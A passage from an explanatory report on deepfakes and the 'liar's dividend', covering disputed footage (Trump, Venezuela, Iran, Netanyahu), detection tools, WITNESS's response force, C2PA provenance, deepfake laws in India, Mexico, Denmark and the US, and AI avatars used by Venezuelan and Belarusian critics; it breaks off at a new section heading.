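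The bag incident mattered little, and Trump's own staff had already undercut his denial. It attracted attention because he then described the strategy openly: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He may have been joking, but a politician who says in advance that he might blame AI makes the excuse less believable when he uses it.

The other video came from Trump's administration and showed a US strike on a speedboat in the Caribbean. Trump said the strike had killed 11 members of a Venezuelan gang. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said it was "very likely" that AI had created the video. Reuters (2025) ran a manipulation-detection tool on the footage and found no sign of tampering, though it described this as an initial check.

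The Venezuelan government soon had reason to treat the strike as real. The next day the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, called it an "illegal massacre" and showed pictures of the destroyed boat on his television programme (Atlas News, 2025). The following week he said that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people", according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*. A government cannot easily call a video fake and also use it as proof of a crime. Anyone else who wanted to hold Washington responsible for the deaths also needed the strike to be real.

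Checks do not always show whether footage is real. Two weeks later, Trump released partly blurred footage of another strike. Reuters' *Trump says US struck another Venezuelan drug vessel, killing three* (2025) noted that the blurring made it impossible to confirm whether anyone had manipulated the video. People who release blurred footage leave room for doubt even if it is genuine.

During the US and Israeli war with Iran in 2026, Trump blamed AI again, writing that images of burning buildings and ships were "FAKE NEWS, generated by AI". It is unclear whether this was a false denial, because Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, an article for the news agency AFP, quotes the remark without establishing which images he meant or whether they were genuine. By then AFP had debunked more than 500 false claims about the war, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. When so many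 fakes exist, a leader who dismisses all unwelcome evidence as fake will sometimes be right, which makes the habit harder to condemn.

Iranian officials made their own evidence easier to dismiss. After a strike on 28 February killed children at an elementary school in Minab, an official Iranian account posted a photograph of a child's backpack covered in blood and dust. AFP concluded that AI had very likely generated it. The strike and the deaths were real, but anyone who wanted to deny them could now cite a fake photograph. Few people online seemed to mind, and one Reddit user wrote that "the meaning is real".

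Supporters of a protest movement can make its genuine evidence easier to dismiss by spreading fakes. In autumn 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, exposed an Israeli-backed campaign that spread AI-generated videos urging Iranians to overthrow their rulers (Citizen Lab, *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video*, 2026). The Iranian authorities can cite that real campaign when they dismiss a protester's genuine video as a foreign fabrication.

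Private individuals also dismissed real evidence without officials telling them to. Chopra reports that social media users falsely accused the *New York Times* of publishing AI-generated pictures of the war, including one of a large crowd in Tehran celebrating the new ayatollah, Mojtaba Khamenei. That accusation hurt the newspaper, but it also hurt Iran's rulers by casting doubt on real evidence of their support.

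### When a ruler cannot prove that he is alive

The clearest recent case of doubt about real footage working against an incumbent is that of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces how the claim began. On 9 March 2026, people claimed that an Iranian missile had killed his brother. Two days later, Netanyahu missed a meeting, and someone posted a video, apparently AI-generated, of a man resembling him lying on rubble. On 12 March he gave a televised press conference, and in one frame he seemed to have six fingers. The extra finger was an effect of the light on his palm, but many people concluded that he was dead and that Israel was using an AI double to hide it.

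Netanyahu responded on 15 March with a video from a café, in which he joked about the rumour and held up both hands. Sceptics said that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. The evidence that the video was real is strong. The café published its own pictures of the visit, the interior matched earlier footage, and Farid's company found no trace of AI in the picture or the sound. Researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results but established that the screen showed a date in 2026.

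None of this ended the rumour. One detection tool rated the café video "96.9 percent AI-generated", and sceptics shared the result. This is the unlucky case in the calculation above, where a genuine recording fails a check and people believe it less than if nobody had checked it. Grok, the chatbot built into X, also called the new footage fake. The fact-checking site BOOM described a loop in which the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. By 17 March he was filming himself with the American ambassador, who said the president had asked him to make sure the prime minister was all right. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" had appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days.

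The count includes jokes and rebuttals, so it does not show how many people believed the claim, or how many of those who did were Israelis whose opinion could affect his position. He seems to have lost mostly time and dignity. He could also call on a press office, an ambassador and fact-checkers around the world. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it," said Alberto Fittarelli of the Citizen Lab. A dissident in hiding, for example, could not invite reporters to a café to prove that she was alive.

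Doubt of this kind can threaten a ruler more seriously than it did Netanyahu, whose doubters were mostly posting on social media. Schiff and colleagues cite Gabon, where the government released a video to show that the president was healthy. An allegation that the video was a deepfake helped provoke a military coup, which failed.

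## Who can prove that evidence is real?

A small newsroom defending a leaked recording can't get the help Netanyahu had, and it often has only hours to respond. It can run detection software, compare the recording with other footage, produce a record of where the file came from, or rely on an institution that people trust. How much these methods help depends partly on what the recording shows, because a conversation in a minister's office may leave no other evidence, unlike a beating in a crowded square.

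### Detection software

Detection means judging from a file's content whether AI made or altered it. Developers usually train a detector on genuine and AI-made files until it picks up the traces that generators leave, such as odd fine texture or inconsistent motion between frames. The detector scores each file, and the user chooses the threshold above which to call a file fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. Running a detector takes minutes and costs little, but interpreting the result takes more skill. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from early 2024, lists free tools and one that costs almost $20 a month.

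Social media platforms compress the videos that people upload, which removes much of the fine detail that detectors rely on. For *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-manipulated, and re-encoded each one between one and 20 times with settings measured on WhatsApp, TikTok, X and other platforms. They set 18 research detectors to flag only 1% of genuine videos, and at that setting none caught more than 15% of the fakes. The one that caught the most could tell real from fake well in clean files, but did little better than chance after five re-encodings. The study's 225 volunteers, including 13 AI specialists, judged 22 of the clips and were right 55% of the time, the same score they would have got by calling every clip fake. They mistook about a third of the genuine clips for AI.

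These detectors are less useful for defending a genuine recording than for exposing a fake. Suppose a recording is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and a newsroom runs the best of the 18 detectors, which caught 14% of fakes at the strict setting. If the detector flags the recording, the chance that it is fake rises from 50% to 93%, but if the detector passes it, the chance that it is genuine rises only to 54%, because most fakes also pass.

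Commercial tools do better, at least on still images. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested several in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos from Purdue University's database of political deepfakes, most of them American. The best tool classified 93.5% of the images correctly. On video, the best tool reached 77% and gave no verdict on some files. Labelling every video fake would have scored higher, because more than four in five were fake. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors with 99% accuracy on an older laboratory collection fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes, which often carry captions, stickers and filters.

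Detectors' accuracy also depends on language, though perhaps less than it used to. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) tested four detectors trained on English videos of people talking, and their scores fell by 3 to 19% in Chinese and 10 to 13% in Spanish. *AT-ADD* (2026), a competition for audio detectors, compared 58 languages. The five best systems averaged 81.7 out of 100 in languages with little training material and 86.8 in those with the most, but the winner's scores were almost equal, at 90.2 and 91.8. *SpeechFake* (2025) found that a model first trained on speech in many languages worked better on unfamiliar languages. The gap therefore seems to depend on how much effort developers put into a language, and a small Cambodian newsroom has little influence over that.

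A government can buy several tools and hire analysts to explain the results, and it may hold the original file. But journalists can get some good help for free. Northwestern University has offered them a detection service since July 2024, and *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) lists AFP, the BBC and the *New York Times* among the service's users.

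Free detection tools also help people who want to discredit a recording, since those people need only one bad result. If five tools each wrongly flag one genuine recording in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, a genuine recording has a 41% chance of being flagged by at least one. The chance is probably lower in practice, because real tools share weaknesses. But a single bad result helped keep the rumour of Netanyahu's death going.

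### What WITNESS learned from disputed recordings

WITNESS is a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video. In March 2023 it launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects local reporters, fact-checkers and activists with forensic experts. By early 2024 the Force had 15 teams with about 40 experts, according to GIJN. It mostly helped people who had little access to detection tools, and its capacity was limited.

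WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* describes the Force's first two years. Audio recordings made up 64% of the cases, videos 31% and images 5%. Africa, Asia and Europe each accounted for a little under a third of the cases, and Latin America for the rest. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result, often because the files were heavily compressed or the tools lacked suitable training data. In 33%, the experts turned to other methods, such as checking metadata or tracking the accounts that spread the file.

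The overview does not give the number of cases or how long answers took, although speed is vital when an election is two days away. The example cases that Roca and colleagues give fall into three categories but seem to share one numbering sequence, which runs up to 85. If so, the Force had handled roughly 85 cases by July 2025, or about three a month. Even several times that number would be small compared with the supply of disputed recordings. In September 2026 WITNESS opened its first regional Force, in Brazil, before the country's elections.

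WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) reports that about a third of the cases partners sent involved genuine material that someone had wrongly called AI-generated. Sam Gregory, then the group's director, described these cases as examples of the liar's dividend, but the comment attributes the false labels to confused audiences as well as politicians. Partners also choose which files to send, and presumably send the hard and important ones. The figure therefore shows that defending genuine recordings is a large part of the work, but it doesn't measure how often officials lie about them.

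*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that experts need more effort to prove that something is genuine than to prove that it is fake. One clear flaw can expose a fake, but no single feature of a genuine recording rules out every kind of forgery. In Bolivia, a leaked audio file seemed to show former president Evo Morales planning to disrupt an election. The experts received only a recording of the leak playing on another device. A linguist who was a native Spanish speaker helped them confirm, from the grammar and speech rhythms, that it was authentic. In another Bolivian case, experts made an AI version of businessman Marcelo Claure's voice and compared it with the disputed recording.

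Voice comparison needs authentic samples, and far fewer exist for a private person than for a president. *Disassembling the Machine*, a Brazilian guide to the 2026 elections by Coding Rights, likewise warns that detection works well for public figures with a large online presence but poorly for people with little. A critic who has recorded a president can therefore prove the recording is real more easily than an unknown activist can prove that a recording of her is fake.

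The errors can also work against the authorities. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video from a court case against protesters because of blurred sections and a red circle, which the experts recognised as ordinary editing. The prosecution probably supplied the video, in which case the mistake would have helped the protesters.

From such cases WITNESS developed a benchmark called TRIED. It is a checklist for judging detection tools, and does not rank them. As anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, set out, it covers

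- performance on the poor-quality files that people actually share
- clear explanations of results
- access for the people who need the tool
- fairness across languages and groups of people
- regular updates
- fit with other ways of checking a file.

WITNESS also built a test set with Microsoft and Northwestern and contributed real cases to it. The set has more than 50,000 files, including 40,000 fake audio clips. The clips last less than four seconds on average and use sentences from a collection of English speech, so they test little of what makes a long, noisy phone call in Khmer hard to judge.

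### Comparison with other footage and locations

Investigators can also check a recording against the place and time it is supposed to show. They match buildings and shadows to maps and satellite images, compare the weather with official records, and look for videos of the same event from other angles. The software costs little, but the work can take a skilled person hours or days. Someone who knows the street can do it faster.

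Evidence is easiest to prove real when it shows a public event. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own campaign speech as a deepfake. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) points out that the video showed a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter from several camera angles, which would have been almost impossible to fake. After a glacial collapse caused floods in Nepal in August 2026, some people online called the disaster a hoax. Full Fact's *No, the Nepal flash flood was not a hoax* answered with eyewitness videos, satellite images and seismic measurements. Even a government that wanted to deny such an event would struggle to suppress so many independent sources.

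But a match with a real place does not prove that a video is authentic. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, an article by WITNESS staff, describes a video that Iranian state media circulated in June 2025 of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Some investigators located the explosions precisely and declared the footage genuine, but experts using detection tools found blurring and odd blast effects that suggested AI manipulation. The strike happened, but the experts never settled whether the video was authentic.

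That may be enough for a critic, who usually needs people to accept that the police fired on a crowd, even if they doubt one clip. The same weakness also lets a government add a fabricated video to a real event. According to the Reuters Institute article, Israel's video of its strike on Evin prison was a convincing fabrication that major newsrooms had validated.

Comparison helps much less with recordings of secret meetings. A single camera recorded Montesinos paying Kouri, and no bystander could have filmed it from a second angle. A newsroom that received such a tape today would have to look for a bank record or a witness to corroborate it. The Force's large share of audio cases suggests that this problem is common, because a leaked phone call has no visible landmarks to check against other images.

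States have some advantages in proving whether evidence is real. They have satellites and street cameras, and can withhold the footage. They can also shut down the internet, which keeps bystanders' videos from circulating. Small newsrooms can save time by checking footage with chatbots, but this is risky. When WITNESS staff gave ChatGPT an AI-generated clip labelled as the Gaza border, it suggested real crossing points and did not notice that the scene was artificial.

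### Provenance can protect a witness or expose one

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from and how people edited it. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A compatible camera or app calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, attaches a record of how the file was made, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the file or the record has changed since. Editing software can add further signed entries. WITNESS (2026) compares this record to a recipe, because it can show that a picture came from a real camera and that someone later used AI to brighten it.

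A signed record gives a photographer positive evidence that a picture is real, which a detector cannot provide. Watermarks in AI-generated files identify fakes instead. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, used OpenAI's Verify tool on supposed before-and-after pictures of a flooded Nepalese town and found a hidden SynthID watermark in each. But a missing watermark proves little, because a forger can use a generator that doesn't add one. Fact-checkers also depend on the companies whose tools read the watermarks, and Google's tool gave contradictory results for the White House picture of Levy Armstrong.

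Digitally signing a file to record its origin takes almost no time once a newsroom has suitable equipment. Reporters Without Borders' *Responding to Deepfakes* advises media organisations to authenticate everything they publish, so that audiences can distinguish it from imitations. But Wojciak and anlen say these provenance records are far from widely or consistently adopted. Platforms may strip the record when someone uploads a file, and a copy of a leaked recording may never have had one. A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

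Human rights groups have two main worries about the standard. One is that the record could expose the person who filmed. A time and a location may be enough for police to find her, and if her phone always signs with the same key, they can link all her videos even if the record doesn't name her. For this reason, in November 2026 WITNESS called for stronger privacy protections in American provenance laws (*Reality Check*). The other worry is that people will distrust unsigned footage, which may come from an old phone or from someone who removed the record for safety. Lin and colleagues fear the opposite mistake, that people will trust misleading content because it has no AI label.

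The standard's designers reply that it does not require anyone's name. The signature normally identifies a device or a piece of software, location is optional, and a publisher can remove sensitive entries and leave a note that something is missing. They also say that a valid record shows only that a file matches its stated history, not that its content is true, and that a missing record is not evidence of forgery. If the record is stripped from a file, the standard allows an invisible watermark to lead back to a stored copy. The two sides overlap, since WITNESS has itself held a leading role in the coalition, according to its *Our Work on AI*.

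The reply accurately describes what the standard permits. But the standard cannot stop a government from requiring names, a phone maker from recording locations by default, or a minister from asking on television why a video has no signature. Removing the time and place also removes much of what would have vindicated the witness, so some people will have to choose between safety and proof. A ministry rarely faces that choice, because it wants the public to know that it filmed the footage. A small newsroom benefits from the standard when its own staff film openly, and an anonymous source benefits least.

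### The word of a trusted institution

Few readers can repeat a forensic test, so most have to trust whoever reports the result. GIJN calls trust in the media the most important defence against audio deepfakes. Outlets earn that trust through years of accurate reporting, so a new one has to rely on the reputation of others. When a video blamed the Nepal floods on a burst dam, the Philippine fact-checkers at VERA Files asked India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit for help. The unit ran five detection tools and examined the footage by eye before concluding that AI had made it.

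Governments can imitate the authority of fact-checkers. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes War on Fakes, a website that appeared the day before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The site copies the look and language of Western fact-checkers but spreads Russian propaganda, and Russian state media promote it.

Overloading fact-checkers also weakens them. They already have more AI-generated falsehoods to check. One study found that fact-checks of such falsehoods rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025, according to Agência Brasil (2026). Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, adds to their workload by sending them fakes to check. The Finnish company CheckFirst exposed the campaign in June 2024. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* reports that the senders had approached more than 800 organisations, often with the words "Please Check". Most of the material attacked Ukraine, France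 or Germany. The senders wanted to waste journalists' time, and may also have hoped that published debunks would bring the false stories to a larger audience.

| Report | What it counted | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| First, June 2024 | Posts on Twitter aimed at newsrooms | About 2,400 |
| First, June 2024 | Emails | More than 200 |
| Third, since September 2024 | Emails | More than 700 |
| Third, since September 2024 | Different fakes | Nearly 600 |
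| Third, since September 2024 | People and institutions impersonated | More than 180 |

The early counts come from a news report on Nordot, and the later ones from CheckFirst. The New Daily (2024) gives a much higher figure of at least 71,000 emails, but does not make clear whether they all went to Australian organisations. That figure may include every copy sent, since 200 emails to 350 recipients each would make 70,000 copies.

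The campaign got some of the publicity it seems to have wanted. By June 2024, fact-checkers had published more than 250 articles that mentioned its false stories, according to Nordot. The operation may later have sent more material while causing some fact-checkers less trouble. EU DisinfoLab advertised a webinar on how it had reached record numbers on every measure. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that its impact on fact-checkers in southeastern Europe had greatly diminished, and credits greater awareness and better digital security. None of these sources measures how many hours newsrooms lost or which investigations they dropped.

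A rough calculation shows why awareness could make such a difference. If checking one fake takes two hours, one team could check 600 in 1,200 hours, about seven months' work for one person. If 800 organisations each checked all 600 separately, they would spend 960,000 hours. Fact-checkers who share their findings can therefore handle a very large number of fakes, and CheckFirst now advises them to mention the wider campaign whenever they report on one of its fakes. A newsroom with nobody to share findings with, perhaps because its government has closed the other independent outlets, has to check everything itself.

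## Do laws against deepfakes protect critics or governments?

A law can make a deepfake illegal and force platforms to remove it, whereas a fact-checker can only publish a finding. The law could therefore be the better remedy for a reporter who has no forensic expert to call. But where officials decide which fakes are illegal, the law also gives them a new way to remove criticism or jail critics. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), the latest yearly survey by the American organisation Freedom House, finds that recent AI laws took narrow approaches to real problems, but that government actors abused some of them.

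### Four kinds of law

A criminal ban punishes people for making or spreading certain fakes. A likeness right lets people object to imitations of their own face or voice. A takedown deadline limits how long a platform may take to remove material after a valid request. A labelling duty requires platforms or users to mark AI-generated material but lets it stay online.

| Law | Who can invoke it | Who decides first | Protection for journalism and satire |
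|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban (San Luis Potosí, Mexico) | Prosecutors | Police and prosecutors, then a judge | An exception that fails if the state proves intent to harm |
| Likeness right (Denmark) | The person imitated | The platform or a court | Parody and satire exempt, as the government proposed it |
| Takedown deadline (India) | Courts and government authorities | The platform, within three hours | The platform may refuse, but risks its legal immunity |
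| Takedown deadline (United States) | The person shown | The platform, within 48 hours | Covers intimate images only |
| Labelling duty (India) | Nobody needs to complain | The platform | Labelled material can stay online |

Labelling is the mildest of these, since a satirist can still publish. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reports that India dropped a draft requirement for labels to cover 10% of the picture and now asks only that they be "prominent". Labelling still poses two risks to critics. If a platform wrongly labels a genuine recording of a minister as AI-generated, the minister can cite the label to dismiss the recording. The Indian rules also call for permanent metadata or unique identifiers, where possible, to help trace material, and the police might use these to find whoever made a satirical video.

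### India's three-hour deadline

India's information technology ministry issued its rules on 10 February 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). The rules cut the time platforms have to remove material flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. Complaints about intimate images or impersonation have a two-hour deadline.

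Officials said 36 hours was too slow once a post had gone viral, and they have a point. The fake recording of Monika Tódová reached Facebook at 15:05 two days before Slovakia's election. A 36-hour deadline starting then would have expired in the early hours of election day.

But the shorter deadlines apply to all content, not only AI-generated posts (LexisNexis, *What has government laid down on AI labelling?*, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that authorities can order the removal of anything illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. A rule presented as a response to deepfakes therefore also speeds up the removal of genuine videos and written jokes.

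Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes two provisions of India's Information Technology Act. Section 69A permits blocking orders on specified grounds. Section 79 covers unlawful content more broadly, and platforms that leave such content up risk losing their "safe harbour", or immunity from liability for what users post. The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre set up a contentious portal, Sahyog, as part of this system.

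The threat to safe harbour gives platforms a strong reason to remove lawful posts. Suppose a post is worth *v* to a platform, and wrongly keeping an unlawful post costs it *L*. If *p* is the chance that the post is unlawful, removal pays whenever

p > v / L.

If a post is worth $1 to the platform and leaving up an unlawful one would lose it $10,000, the platform is financially better off removing anything with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being unlawful. It would then delete even a post that was 99.9% likely to be legal. A careful review could show that the risk was low enough to keep the post up, but three hours leaves little time for one. The rules require officials to give reasons in their notices, but the user will rarely have a chance to respond before the post is removed.

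Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why* reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India from January to June, up from 28,000 in the same months a year earlier. The deadline alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because it took effect only on 20 February and does not itself increase the number of orders. The total doesn't separate political speech from other content, such as fraudulent advertisements, and one order may cover many copies of a post.

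Some of the affected material was political. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) describes officials using Section 79(3)(b) to make Meta and X take down posts by journalists, political parties, activists and media organisations, with little transparency or legal recourse. Surya and Usmani open their article on blocked users with Prashanth Rangaswamy, a film critic who had posted satire on X about a political party in Tamil Nadu. *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, describes a crackdown on dissent on social media in October 2026, when protesters were demanding the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner.

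These accounts show that critics lost posts, but not that the posts involved AI or would have stayed up under the old deadline. The government could already order removals. The 2026 rules required faster removal, which matters a great deal during a protest because a post restored a week later comes too late.

### The arrests in San Luis Potosí

The Mexican law followed a video that spread on Facebook in 2025, in which a criminal gang in the state of San Luis Potosí accused the governor, Ricardo Gallardo, of corruption. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Journalists in Mexican state of San Luis Potosí jailed* (2026), Gallardo said that the video contained AI-manipulated images of him, and the state amended its penal code the next month. It is unclear whether the images were manipulated, and the gang is not a reliable source for the corruption claim.

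The full text of the three new offences appears in CNDH's *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad* (2025), a legal challenge by Mexico's National Human Rights Commission.

| Offence | Prison term | Longest term with aggravating factors |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to imitate a real person's appearance, voice or identity without consent | 1 to 3 years | 4.5 years, for example if the aim is to harm a reputation |
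| Spreading false AI content as real in order to cause public alarm | 2 to 5 years | 7.5 years, for example on social media |
| Knowingly faking official statements or actions with AI in order to alter public trust in institutions or endanger state security | 3 to 6 years | 9 years, for example during an election |

The heaviest sentence, for damaging trust in institutions, was twice the maximum for ruining a person's reputation. The offence of damaging trust did not require the content to deceive anyone, so an obvious AI caricature of the governor could qualify.

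Each article exempted journalism, academic work, art, parody and political criticism unless the circumstances proved an intent to cause the relevant harm. For the first offence, this meant harm to a person's honour, reputation or private life. A reporter who exposes a corrupt governor usually wants to damage his reputation, so the exception was weakest for the journalists who most needed it. Police could also still arrest someone before a judge had considered whether the exception applied.

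The commission argued that the offences were too vague, relied too heavily on criminal law and inhibited free expression. The Supreme Court accepted the challenge for review on 19 December 2025 (Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación, *Acción de inconstitucionalidad 132/2025*, 2025), but the law remained in force.

On 21 May 2026 state police arrested Eréndira Reyes, who runs a magazine and the Facebook news page San Wicho Times, and her daughter Alejandra Hermosillo, who is also a journalist. The prosecutor's office alleged "deliberate and illegal manipulation of the digital identity of the victim" but did not name the victim. Two local reporters told the Committee to Protect Journalists that the case concerned the gang's video, and that they believed the indictments were retaliation for critical coverage of Gallardo. Neither his office nor the prosecutor's answered the committee's calls.

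The gang's video spread before the law existed, so the two women could be fairly prosecuted only for something they did later. *El Imparcial*'s *Ley IA en San Luis Potosí* (2026) mentions allegedly falsified audio recordings instead. The women may have published a fake, but the authorities jailed them without saying publicly what it was or whom it showed. *El Imparcial* reported their release on 7 June, 17 days after the arrests.

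The state congress repealed all three articles on 30 July, at Gallardo's request. Estrada (2026), in *Congreso de San Luis Potosí deroga la Ley Serrano*, reports that the session began an hour and a half early, which surprised some legislators. The retreat may not last, since Gallardo had said before the repeal that he would propose a measure to regulate the media and curb "fake news" (GlobalMedia, *Ricardo Gallardo anuncia derogación de artículos que ‘regulan’ la IA*).

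The law may have affected more people than the two women. In Pulso's *"Ley Serrano", un arma vs. periodistas* (2026), the local journalist Brenda Rocha says the authorities detained three journalists and that complaints named others. One complaint came from Héctor Serrano, the legislator the law is named after. Rocha belongs to a journalists' group that opposed the law, and the Committee to Protect Journalists could not confirm reports of further warrants.

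Mexican politicians used criminal law against unwelcome reporting long before AI. *Libertad de expresión ante nuevas iniciativas a marcos normativos* (2026), a presentation by the free-expression group Article 19, describes a mayor in Guanajuato who filed a criminal complaint over a 2004 interview in which he was accused of misusing public money. In 2009 the Supreme Court called criminal law the most dangerous way to restrict rights and said a democracy should use it only as a last resort. Article 19 argues that San Luis Potosí used the same old method but framed it in terms of AI.

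### Laws meant to help victims

Denmark recently amended its copyright law so that an unauthorised deepfake violates a person's right to their own likeness and voice, Free Press Unlimited reports. When the Danish government proposed the change in 2025, it said people would be able to demand removal and seek compensation, and that parody and satire would stay legal. A victim wouldn't have to persuade a prosecutor to act. But ministers have the same right, so a reporter could still have to defend a satirical clip in court.

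The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is narrower. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. While the Act was still a bill, President Trump told Congress that he would use it himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was. The restriction to intimate images should prevent most such political uses. But the removal procedure gives the person who posted the material no formal right of reply, so false requests could still get lawful posts removed.

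Journalists elsewhere have had mixed results from the law, because it is far easier to punish one identified person than to close a large website. The Dutch television host Welmoed Sijtsma brought a case against the man who made a sexual deepfake of her, and he received 180 hours of community service. In Italy, a website with millions of users carried AI-generated nudes of the presenters Selvaggia Lucarelli and Francesca Barra. The police opened an investigation, but the site was still online when Free Press Unlimited described the case.

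EU law fills only part of this gap. Free Press Unlimited notes that the Digital Services Act's removal duty applies to very large platforms but not to places such as Telegram channels, and that national law still determines which content is illegal.

### Do the bans reduce exposure?

Shultz's audit of EU parliamentarians did not find lower exposure to deepfake pornography in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes. Shultz attributes this to poor enforcement and does not conclude that the policies failed, which the comparison could not establish anyway.

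- **Why countries pass laws.** A country where many politicians have been victims is more likely to pass one, which would make the law look useless or even harmful.
- **Timing.** Italy created its offence in October 2025, only nine months before the audit, and many of the images may be older.
- **Location.** A ban may deter people at home without affecting a website run from abroad.
- **What the audit counted.** It included leftover search results. Google still returned 47 records from one seized website more than a month after the seizure, so a successful takedown could still count as exposure.

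There are also only 27 countries to compare, and their laws differ. A better study would follow the same politicians before and after a law took effect, alongside similar politicians in countries without one.

Enforcement against websites can help. Shortly before Shultz published, the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight sites, which ended the exposure of 19 parliamentarians, about one in eight of those affected.

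### What makes a law easy to turn against critics?

How a law defines the harm seems to matter most. Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a law in the state of Sinaloa against using AI to manipulate intimate sexual images without consent, according to the local news site El Reportero de la Comunidad. The newspaper El Cronista reports that the same court struck down another state's cyber-harassment offence because words such as "offend" and "intimidate" were too broad. Officials can't easily use a law about sexual images against an article on a budget, but they can call almost any damaging article an attack on public trust.

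An exception for journalism is hard to design. San Luis Potosí's exception depended on motive, so a prosecutor could defeat it by showing that the reporter wanted to do damage. A blanket exception for anything labelled news would protect forgers such as Storm-1516, which builds imitation newspapers. Article 19 prefers a test of "actual malice", under which the person suing must prove an intent to harm or gross disregard for the truth. It also wants such cases heard in civil courts, with a right of reply as a less restrictive remedy. This approach would protect people who make honest mistakes and keep reporters out of jail. But civil suits are expensive, and a governor can usually afford to litigate for longer than the editor of a Facebook page can.

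A short removal deadline is easy to justify for intimate images, because public debate loses very little if a platform removes one by mistake. Wrongly removing a video of police violence is a much greater loss, so a court or another independent body should ideally review an order to remove one before it takes effect. Letting only the victim start a case, as Italy does, prevents officials from prosecuting on a stranger's behalf. But it also places the burden on victims, and few of the women journalists in the UN Women survey had gone to the police.

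Even a well-designed law depends on who enforces it. As written, San Luis Potosí's first offence would have covered the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping, if AI made it. But the prosecutors who could have brought that case in Washington worked for the administration that had published the picture. A likeness right like Denmark's would at least have let her sue. Neither law would have helped Dinko Gruhonjić much, because the people who turned his joke against him apparently needed only ordinary editing software.

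## What do critics and journalists gain from the same tools?

The best argument that generative AI helps challengers is that many of them start with very little. It may give a reporter in hiding, a jailed candidate or a group of students without a budget an ability they never had. Critics in Venezuela, Belarus, Pakistan, Türkiye and Kenya have tried using it since late 2023, with very uneven results.

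### Presenters nobody can arrest

After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing the voting tallies. The opposition had collected its own tallies, which it said gave its candidate 64% of the vote. Protests spread, and the government began arresting people. Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* (2024) reports that within about three weeks the authorities had detained nine journalists and charged four with terrorism.

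About a dozen independent outlets then pooled their reporting and had two AI-generated presenters, La Chama and El Pana (slang for "girl" and "friend"), read it on social media. In the first video, the presenters told viewers that they were artificial but that journalists had gathered and verified the news. The Week's *How AI is offering journalists protection from persecution in Venezuela* quotes one organiser, Huertas, as saying that "being on camera is no longer so sensible".

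The avatars hid only the presenter. Somebody still had to phone sources and write the scripts, and the police could look for that person in other ways. A voice reading over photographs would have hidden the presenter almost as well, so AI mainly added the look of a normal newscast. Global Voices gives no audience figures. The government blocked X for ten days that August.

Government-sponsored campaigns had used AI presenters to spread fake news a year before the journalists used them, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024). But the government gained less from them than the journalists did, because a presenter who supports Maduro can safely show her own face.

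The Belarusian opposition went further and used AI to create a fictional politician. No independent candidate could register for the parliamentary election of February 2024, so the exiled opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya endorsed Yas Gaspadar, a chatbot that described itself as a 35-year-old from Minsk. "And the best part? He cannot be arrested!" she wrote, according to Semafor's *Belarusian opposition endorses AI candidate*. RTÉ reports that Gaspadar used ChatGPT and was not on the ballot, although the chatbot's creators had announced that an AI candidate had appeared on the candidate lists for the first time.

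The election was never open to influence. Kłysiński and Żochowski (2024), in *Voting with no alternative*, count 265 candidates for 110 seats and attribute the official turnout of just over 73% largely to pressure at workplaces and places of study. Tsikhanouskaya told RTÉ that the chatbot let her movement explain its programme and answer questions from people inside the country. This helps a small exiled staff, since a chatbot can hold thousands of private conversations at once. But it protects only the fictional politician, because a Belarusian who talks to the chatbot still has the conversation on her phone if the police search it.

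### A voice from prison

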